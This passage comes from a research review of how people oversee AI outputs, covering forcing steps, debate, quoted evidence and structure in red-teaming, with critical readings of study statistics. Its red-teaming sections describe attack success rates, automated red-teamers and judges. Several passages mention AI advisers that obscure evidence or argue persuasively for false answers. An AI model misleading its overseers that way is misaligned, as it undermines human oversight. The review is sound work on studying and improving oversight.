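| Assumption vs "what if" questions | More accurate feedback | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Assumption vs "what if" questions | More changed ratings | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Assumption vs no questions | More changed ratings | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Cramér's *V* runs from 0, for no relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. If two groups of equal size together accepted about half of the faulty outputs, a *V* of 0.19 would mean a gap of 19 percentage points, such as 41% against 60%. That would be a useful difference, although statisticians usually call a *V* of this size small.

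Overreliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with "what if" questions, but neither kind led to a significantly different result from having no questions. Part of the gap between the two kinds may therefore come from "what if" questions increasing overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than these comparisons support.

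Reviewers also objected unnecessarily to sound outputs least often with assumption questions and most often with no questions, but none of these differences was significant. A good review procedure should reduce both missed errors and false rejections. The trial results weakly suggest that assumption questions do this, but don't establish it.

Answering both kinds of question brought no significant improvement over answering none. Participants found the combination more mentally demanding than assumption questions alone, but rated it more helpful than either kind by itself. A company that chose its review procedure by asking staff which one helped would probably have picked the combination.

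Another problem is that the effect sizes in the table treat each person's judgments on different tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for this, but its accuracy estimates go in the opposite direction: 33% with assumption questions, 42% with both kinds, 52% with none and 58% with "what if" questions. Yet they describe the model as consistent with their main results.

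The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers are swapped in the model. It ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw data. In the model, people also do better on the faulty outputs, while in the raw data they do worse. If the answers are swapped, accuracy was about 67% with assumption questions and 48% with no questions, which would be a large benefit. But the two tests reported for that difference give *p*-values of 0.002 and 0.33, so it is unclear whether assumption questions are better than no questions.

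Even the advantage over "what if" questions may have come from hints about where the plan was weak, rather than from the kind of thinking involved. GPT-4o wrote a tailored list of possible assumptions for each step, whereas the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. In addition, 45 people finished in the assumption group, compared with 60 in the group without questions. If the groups started out equal, at least a quarter of the assumption group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

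Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. After reading the assumption question, they returned to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to have relied on information missing from the source document. Both kinds of question led people to go back to source material they had skipped. But "what if" questions require reviewers to imagine consequences, which is harder than comparing an assumption directly with the request and may not lead them to the fault. One participant said a "what if" question interrupted their thinking.

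The same approach would be easy to try on a coding assistant. Suppose its plan for tidying a database includes deleting every account that nobody has used for a year. A reviewer who has to name the assumption behind this step would write that nobody needs those accounts, and could then ask the person who requested the work whether that is true. However, a missing step has no assumption to name, so reviewers also need to be asked what the plan leaves out.

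Requiring people to write more doesn't necessarily help. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment on manipulative chatbots, compliance with steered recommendations was 53.7% when people only saw timely warnings and 63.0% when they also had to write a response to each warning. The second figure did not differ significantly from the first, or from compliance without any warnings. The experiment therefore doesn't support adding the writing step, although with 150 people spread over five groups, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

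### Whether it depends on the reviewer

Psychologists use "need for cognition" to mean how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Questionnaires measure it by asking people how strongly they agree that, for example, they prefer complex problems to simple ones. It reflects motivation rather than ability. It could explain why forcing steps help some reviewers more than others, since someone who dislikes thinking hard may do only the minimum the step requires.

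Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into a higher and a lower half on this trait.

| Result when the AI was wrong | Higher half: AI shown immediately | Higher half: forcing step | Lower half: AI shown immediately | Lower half: forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's suggestion | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

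They conclude that forcing steps mostly benefited people who enjoy thinking, because some improvements were significant in the half of participants who enjoy it more but not in the other half. That isn't enough to show that the halves differ. Overreliance fell by about 26% of its starting level in both halves, and both became about three times as likely to remove the right ingredient. The half who enjoy thinking more seemed to gain clearly more only on the harder task of also finding the best replacement.

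Vejandla and colleagues (2025) tested three forcing steps with 373 participants who received AI recommendations while making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the steps reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced, and the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

Need for cognition may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. In the meal experiment, forcing steps still helped people with need-for-cognition scores in the lower half to find the right ingredient. Ghosh and colleagues' model of accuracy did not improve significantly when they let the effect of the questions vary with people's traits and experience. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes research on 1,000 students at Beijing Normal University in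 which a general willingness to think strongly influenced how they dealt with ChatGPT's answers. But a trait can affect how carefully people check an AI without determining whether a forcing step helps them.

The task itself seems a better explanation. Someone who looks again at a photograph of a meal can see the rice that the AI overlooked. A patient's file doesn't show whether the patient will become violent, so a reviewer who thinks harder may find nothing definite to set against the AI's recommendation. If so, forcing steps, like checklists, should work best when the reviewer could recognise the error but hasn't looked for it. Testing this would require the same people to try the same steps on both kinds of task.

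### Whether reviewers would keep doing it

Forcing steps may also fail because people dislike them. When the AI was wrong, participants in the meal experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is.

The evidence that people dislike forcing steps is weaker than that suggests. When people rated how much they would like to use the system often on a five-point scale, the average was 3.62 with a forcing step and 3.78 without one, not a significant difference. The case for a trade-off relies mainly on correlations between ratings and performance, which could arise because people who trust an AI both like using it and follow its mistakes. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy thinking, who also seemed to gain the most from forcing steps. Their average was 3.44 with a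 forcing step and 3.75 without. The others showed no such dislike.

The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, quoted by Communications of the ACM, thinks that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may accept systems that demand mental effort, while consumers usually abandon them. Employers can also make such systems compulsory, but reviewers may then comply without thinking, for example by entering any answer to reveal the AI's, or by reading email during a 30-second wait.

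The experiments were too short to show whether this happens. The meal study took 15 minutes on average and the one on AI plans about an hour, while the doctors worked through 30 cases. None of these researchers brought people back later, and neither did Agudo and colleagues. A forcing step doesn't depend on memory the way training does, but people can get used to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings, although varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline. Claude Code's approval prompt also forces people to stop before a command runs, and it led to the approval fatigue that Anthropic describes.

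Using the steps less often might reduce both the resentment and the loss of attention. Buçinca and colleagues propose using them only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Their group at Harvard later built a system that uses test questions to estimate how much each person relies on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily. A team without such a system could choose outputs based on how much harm an error would do. A 30-second wait takes about 83 hours in total if applied to 10,000 outputs, but about four hours if applied only to the 500 most dangerous.

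## Giving reviewers opposing arguments or a research guide

Even a reviewer who stops to think may not recognise an error, because the AI often has more knowledge of the subject. For example, a manager may have to approve an AI's reading of a foreign contract, or a developer may have to approve its explanation of an unfamiliar encryption method. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways to check AI systems in this situation, usually by having an AI help the reviewer.

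### Why following the AI is hard to beat

A reviewer who knows little can match the AI's accuracy, the deference baseline, by accepting every answer. A slower procedure therefore has to beat that baseline, or at least catch the most serious errors, and not just improve on the reviewer's unaided accuracy. For example, someone who is right 55% of the time alone and 70% of the time after questioning an AI would still have done better to accept its answers if the AI is right 75% of the time.

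People who review AI advice are often less accurate than the advice alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right about three times in four. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%, which left their accuracy about 11 percentage points below that of the advice. Richer displays of the advice made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

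### Reading the case for both answers

Reviewers who expect the AI to be right may notice mainly what supports its answer. One way to make them consider alternatives is to have the AI argue for each possible answer, which is simpler than analysis of competing hypotheses. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this method in the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*.

The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. Half then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. (GPT-4 wrote them according to the paper's main text, but ChatGPT 3.5 did according to its appendix.) Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven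 minutes per question, and gave a final probability. They knew that it was usually but not always right. It had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

| Result | Read both arguments | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (AI alone: 75%) | 73% | 69% |
| Shift towards the AI's answer, in log-odds | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

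A shift of 1.07 in log-odds would take someone from 50% to 74% confidence in the AI's answer, and a shift of 1.60 would take them to 83%. So the arguments reduced the AI's influence, but they did not significantly increase people's gain in accuracy between their first and final answers. Both groups were less accurate than the AI, though the difference was statistically significant only for people who did not see the arguments.

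The more encouraging result comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not planned. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if the whole four-point gap in overall accuracy came from those questions, the gap on them would be 16 points.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. The catch rate was about twice this false rejection rate. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, it has to be three times as high for people to match the accuracy they would get by accepting every answer. The 37.5% also overstates how well people caught errors themselves, because GPT-3.5 supported the right answer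 during the conversation in 20 of the 72 cases.

The Brier scores seem to contradict the rest. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. People who had read the arguments scored worse, though they were no less accurate. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 questions. One reviewer accepts every answer and gives it an 80% chance. This reviewer is right 75% of the time and scores:

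0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19

A second reviewer reads both arguments and rejects 20 of the AI's answers, ten rightly and ten wrongly, but never gives their own choice more than 60%. They are also right 75% of the time, and they score:

0.75 × 0.4² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.21

The second reviewer caught ten errors and the first caught none. The second still has the worse score, because it penalises their doubts about the many answers they got right. Recchia and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, and caution that it may not hold where the AI is right less often. (Their actual scores are hard to interpret. Under the formula used here, answering 50% every time would score 0.25, better than either group, so they probably used a different version.)

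It is unclear whether the arguments made people better at spotting errors or only less willing to agree with the AI. The arguments reduced the shift towards the AI's answer about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong, which suggests that people only became less willing to agree. But people who read the arguments did not become noticeably less accurate when the AI was right, which suggests that they got better at spotting errors. Each person saw only one wrong answer, so a study designed to settle this would need to show each person more wrong answers.

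### Researching an answer with a guide

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written. Participants then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question, without AI tools.

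One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, on the grounds that it means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". The table summarises its guide to checking that answer.

| Point to research | Priority given by GPT-4 | Helps choose between the options? |
|---|---|---|
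| What *klaku* means | High | Yes |
| What *krixa* means | High | Yes |
| Whether the opening means "At the funeral, I" | Medium | No, both options share it |
| Whether the ending means "can only" | Medium | No, both options share it |
| Whether a better translation exists | Low | No, only these two are on offer |
| Whether idioms or nuances matter | Low | Probably not |

Someone who worked through the whole list would spend much of their 20 minutes on points that can't settle the question. They might also be falsely reassured, because confirming that the opening is correct makes GPT-4 look reliable without showing that it picked the right verb.

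This guide was fairly typical. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points across all the guides, and half of the high-priority ones, were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one point usually seemed helpful, but the reader had to pick it out from the others. The same model also wrote both the answer and the guide, so a misunderstanding that caused a wrong answer could have shaped the guide too.

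The guides did not improve accuracy. People with guides were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Among the first 67 participants, those with guides did slightly but significantly worse. Among the other 39, who had revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer, the guides made no detectable difference. An exploratory analysis suggests that the guides made people more doubtful of GPT-4's correct answers but not of its wrong ones. When GPT-4 was wrong, people with and without guides moved equally far towards its answer, but when it was right, those with guides moved less.

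After sixteen hours of research each, people were therefore about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. Worse, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong and even when they were paid for accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became surer whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. That is plausible, but the available web pages may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case an unbiased researcher would become surer of the wrong answer too. Ruling this out would require many people to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

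The study had only ten such people, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, a much wider spread than in the main groups, and the best two scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answer may have moved both weak and strong researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy. That would help weak researchers but make strong ones less accurate, and it would reduce the benefit of pooling several people's judgments.

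*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports false confidence. In its five experiments, the AI's advice was usually wrong, yet access to it nearly eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know. Rewards for accuracy made them say so somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

### An earlier and more hopeful experiment

The first study by Recchia and colleagues was partly a response to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which found that people talking to a chatbot could do better than either the chatbot alone or people working unaided. Participants in the 2022 study answered multiple-choice exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult.

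| Task | Person alone | AI alone, best method | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Timed reading | 49% | 67% | 77% |

These averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each, but excluded one whose unaided accuracy was higher than any the AI achieved. That was reasonable, since the experiment needed reviewers who knew less than the AI. Showing participants the correct answer after each question was a greater departure from real oversight, and it let them learn which ways of questioning the AI worked.

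Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. The gap was larger in a second set of data from the same researchers, at 3.6 against 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the AI, one might expect longer conversations to have better results. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people instead answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest.

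This strategy could produce the accuracy seen in the experiment without anyone spotting an error by the AI. Working alone, participants were right about 57% of the time, which is what someone would score on four-option questions by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. The AI was also right 57% of the time when asked in the plainest way. If participants accepted its answer whenever they didn't know, instead of guessing, and its knowledge was unrelated to theirs, their accuracy would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%.

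The match doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have talked longer about harder questions, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. The reanalysis also found no such link in the reading task, where people could check the AI's claims against the story. But if the explanation is right for the exam questions, the advantage will shrink as AI systems learn more of what people know, and it will disappear once the AI knows everything the reviewer does.

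### Letting two AIs argue

Debate extends the idea of presenting both sides. Two copies of an AI argue for different answers, replying to each other over several rounds, and a person judges. This is meant to make false claims harder to defend, since an equally capable opponent is looking for their flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, and that answer is wrong about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in consultancies with human judges, many errors arise because the AI obscures the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent could point out that evidence.

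In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o either argued both sides in a debate or acted as a single adviser. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate also led to better probability forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335.

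This is good evidence that debate beats an adviser that is wrong half the time, but not that it beats a normal AI system, which gives the answer it rates most likely. In the single-adviser sessions, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than with debate. If they accepted all of that adviser's answers, they would be right 75% of the time.

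*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a single adviser.

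The increase was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, and unusually low first scores tend to rise anyway. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the single-adviser group about 80. With groups that small, the debate group's 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing or than the single-adviser group's 48.8%.

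Combining the votes of human judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate brought no further improvement.

An AI can also play devil's advocate in a group. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI challenged the majority's opinion. The devil's advocate had little effect on how well groups used AI assistance. People tended to treat it as a person, which may have made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss the matter.

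### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Another approach shows people only what the AI found, without the arguments. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on the realistic task of judging whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%.

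The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on sentences like these. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. A one-round debate had no detectable effect in either case, possibly because people ignored it. Search results with quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, worked best. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, without reducing it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

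Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI in a way that was more accurate than always accepting the AI's rating. They accepted the rating when the AI was confident. For the rest, about one sentence in seven, they used the majority vote of people who saw the quoted evidence. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Much of that gain came from asking people only about the cases where they had an advantage, and from asking several people about each case.

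Quoted evidence may have worked better than the research guides because people could check it immediately, like the highlighted route in the maze experiment, rather than first having to look for something to check. After more practice, unaided people were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, and the evidence no longer helped on the difficult ones. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall.

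Written critiques, another kind of help, have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which CriticGPT, an AI that points out flaws in other outputs, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people assessed a small model's answers to mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam, then assessed its critiques. They were right about the answers 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the model, and about the critiques 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.7%. People did better than the model on both tasks, but the model was wrong more than half the time.

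### What stronger models would change

The models that Recchia and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are far weaker than today's, which makes their results too optimistic in one respect. If people kept the catch rate and false rejection rate of the first study while the AI's accuracy rose to 95%, they would be right only about 80% of the time, 15 percentage points worse than if they accepted everything. They would probably reject fewer correct answers from a better AI, but they would also have fewer clues to its errors, because a stronger model may be wrong without contradicting itself. In 40 of the 72 cases where people overcame a wrong answer, they had got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from its replies, or both.

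A stronger AI can also argue better for a false answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, an earlier study by Khan and colleagues found that more capable single advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more. Debate may suffer less, since the opponent improves too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on four kinds of oversight. In that work, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method, including debate, did worse as the AI under review became stronger.

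The results for the guides are different because the guides failed partly due to their poor quality. A current model could probably leave out the points that both translations share and quote a dictionary entry for each verb. The second study is therefore weak evidence of how well a good guide would work. It gives a stronger reason to doubt that letting people research an answer they have already seen will correct their confidence in it, since better-written reasoning would give them more to agree with.

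## Structure in red-teaming

A reviewer with a research guide has an answer to check, but a red-teamer has to search for faults, and somebody then has to judge whether each find is real. Structure may affect the search and the judging differently. A list of areas to test could lead red-teamers to faults they would have missed, or keep them away from faults that aren't on the list. A written rule for judging mainly has to make different people reach the same verdict on the same response. So evidence from output review may apply to the judging, but we can infer little from it about the search.

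In practice, red-teaming has had little agreed structure. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent exercises and research and found it unclear what the term covers. They think red-teaming is useful, but they also think that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They offer a bank of questions for organisers to answer when planning an exercise.

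### Hit rate, coverage and agreement

The hit rate, which researchers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that a judge counts as exposing a fault. Coverage is the share of relevant areas that the attempts test. Suppose a company wants ten areas tested, such as medical advice and privacy, and two teams make 100 attempts each.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Areas tested | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
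| Attempts per area | 50 | 10 |
| Attempts that exposed a fault | 60 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 30% |
| Coverage | 20% | 100% |
| Areas where the team found a fault | 2 | 7 |

Team A has twice the hit rate because it kept returning to two weak areas. Team B's results are more useful to a developer deciding what to fix before release, but its search is shallow. If one attempt in fifty exposes a certain fault, ten attempts will miss it 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and fifty attempts 36% of the time. Coverage also depends on who wrote the list, since a team can test all ten areas on it and still miss an area the list omits.

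The same trade-off appears in automated red-teaming. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) reports that one method of having an AI write prompts from different people's viewpoints produced more varied prompts than the baseline but had a lower hit rate.

The percentage of responses on which two judges agree can be misleading. Most responses are usually harmless, so a judge who calls every response harmless will agree with a perfect judge on most of them. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. A high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

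### How instructions affect AI red-teamers

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on structure in the search phase, reported in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 38 exercises with human red-teamers and 190 automated methods, and found that the instructions differed on thirteen dimensions, including how precisely they named a harm, how long they were, and whether they included examples or defined what counted as harmful. The instructions for one exercise were simply to make the AI behave badly, while others named a risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm could therefore be doing quite different work.

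The researchers then had an AI rewrite five sets of instructions for human red-teamers, adapting each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making one particular poison. An AI wrote 100 prompts for each version and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. A different AI judged the responses. The table shows the hit rates.

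| Kind of harm | General target | Intermediate target | Specific target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

On average, very broad and very specific targets did better than intermediate ones, but the advantage of very specific targets came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, each step towards a more specific target lowered the hit rate, so these results are not evidence that naming an exact harm generally produces more finds.

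A specific target can also be useful even when it lowers the hit rate. A broad target lets the attacker pursue whatever is easiest, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their hit rates combine harms of different severity. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attempts succeeded when the target was physical harm in general, and 5.3% succeeded when it was the specific harm. A company worried about that poison would learn more from the second figure.

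Other features of the instructions had larger effects. The hit rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was 15.1% when they defined the harm explicitly and 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions had higher hit rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%).

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because the examples and definitions came with the original instructions and the researchers didn't add or remove them. Judging from the overall rates, only two of the five originals had examples and only two had definitions, so anything else that set those documents apart could explain the results. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the simulations with a stronger model, but changing the model doesn't separate the effect of examples from that of other differences between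 the documents. In the researchers' statistical model, the four features together explain only about 6% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

The main limitation is that all the red-teamers were AI models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger a safety refusal. People also imitate examples, but human red-teamers wouldn't face these refusals if they came from the attacking model. The researchers say that simulations can't replace studies of people, so their results are most useful as a list of features to test on human red-teamers.

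The main analysis also measured hit rate, not coverage. Examples could raise the hit rate by leading participants to write many versions of one successful prompt, which would look like Team A's result. Feffer and colleagues cite research by Mohanani and colleagues that found a trade-off between how much information people were given and how diverse their output was. An organiser who adds examples should therefore check whether the extra finds are different faults.

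### Assigning people areas to test

Red-teamers left to themselves may drift towards familiar or easy weaknesses. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this at Google by giving each person a different assignment. Software generated instructions that named a rule for the model to break and a type of use, such as searching for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions could also name a demographic group. The red-teamer chose the topic. The 225 participants produced 8,360 conversations. As in perspective-based reading, people looked for different things, but here the assignments were random.

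Assigning areas seems to be a good way to control where people search, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim, made in the paper's abstract, that STAR's instructions improved coverage. The researchers compared a sample of their conversations with samples from two earlier exercises that had given people more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and sorted them all into 20 themes. By their counts, the three largest themes made up 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR's were no more spread out than the others. However, STAR's largest themes (gender bias, racism and medical topics) were ones the instructions had asked for.

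The comparison was also not an experiment, as Weidinger and colleagues point out. The exercises differed in their models, participants and aims as well as their instructions. An experiment would randomly choose which red-teamers are assigned areas and which pick their own, and give both groups the same model and amount of time.

A fourth sample, of conversations in which ordinary users had flagged something undesirable in a model's behaviour, shows what all three exercises missed. About 44% of these conversations fell into two themes, one on advice and recommendations and the other on images and software. Those two themes made up no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming sample. Some of the flagged answers were probably just unhelpful, and STAR wasn't designed to look for those. Still, a list of assigned areas reflects its author's idea of what could go wrong. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues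 (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, argue that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. An organiser could add an area to the list whenever users report a fault that no assignment would have covered.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that narrow assignments may also make it harder for specialists to use their knowledge, and suggest treating the instructions as starting points in such cases. The guided checklist in the code review trial may have had the same drawback.

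### Helping people search

Only a few experiments have tested other kinds of help on human searchers. *CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few that used random assignment. Its 45 participants tried to write multiple-choice questions about cultural customs that an AI would get wrong. Finding these gaps in knowledge is the same general kind of search as finding dangerous behaviour. One group had fixed descriptions of ways to make a question harder, and the other had an AI that drafted questions and suggested specific changes.

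The AI's help made little difference to the results. Nine models correctly answered an average of 54.3% of the first group's 113 questions and 51.4% of the second group's 139. A gap that small could easily be chance, and the two most accurate models did slightly better on the questions written with AI help. People who had the AI's help agreed more strongly that the system had sparked their creativity (4.19 against 3.58). As with the questions about an AI's plan, people's views of how helpful the procedure was were a poor guide to how well it worked.

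Chiu and colleagues found that the AI's suggestions seemed more useful after several revisions, when people may have run out of ideas. That would be a reason to offer suggestions late in a session. But people chose how often to revise each question, so those who kept going may have differed from those who stopped. Because both groups had some guidance, the experiment also can't show whether guidance is better than none.

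Guidance widened the search in *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025), which asked 24 people to look for problems in an image generator's pictures. Everyone began with a basic tool, then used a version with one type of guidance (either a diagram of what the pictures contained or an AI that suggested prompts and things to check), and finally used a version with both. Each session lasted 15 minutes. With both types of guidance, people tried more prompts and checked the pictures for more things, but they bookmarked fewer findings per prompt (an average of 0.8, compared with 1.2 using the basic tool).

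This looks like a trade-off between coverage and hit rate, but the order of the sessions could also explain it. By the third session people had already found the obvious problems, and some said so. The researchers kept the order fixed because people who had used the full tool might have judged the basic one by what it lacked. Bookmarks are also a rough measure of findings. The experiment therefore shows that guidance can lead people to look in more places, but it doesn't show whether they find more faults. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a newer study with 11 professional red-teamers, has the same problem with session order, since participants worked first unaided, then with suggestions based on risk categories, and then with suggestions based on personas.

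One expert in the *Vipera* study said that if they had started with the AI's guidance, they would probably have relied on it and missed what they noticed by looking at the pictures. This is only one person's account, but starting without guidance would be easy for a team to try.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

A red team's success rate depends on how its attempts are judged as well as on how it searches for failures. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts to get harmful output from a model. The researchers counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

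Automated judges disagree too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had marked 48 as harmful. The judges all agreed with one another on 928 responses. The 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 marked harmful.

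The weakest judge, a moderation tool from OpenAI, flagged 58 responses, only 13 of which the human had marked as harmful. Most of its false alarms were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons. It matched the human on 92% of responses, compared with 95% if it had called every response harmless, and its kappa was only 0.21.

Such differences can change which model looks safer. The human found almost no difference between the two models in the study, with hit rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with one automated judge, and 3.5% and 7.7% with the OpenAI tool, though only the gap with the OpenAI tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This supports the argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) that comparisons of attack success rates often don't justify conclusions about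 which system is safer.

Stating the criteria seems to help automated judges agree with humans. The judge closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81, had written criteria and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The judges differed in other ways too, so the criteria may not fully explain its closer agreement. The human labels also came from one person, the paper's first author, and another annotator might have used a different standard. Even when the judgments stay the same, the hit rate depends on the cutoff. When one AI judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a hit rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

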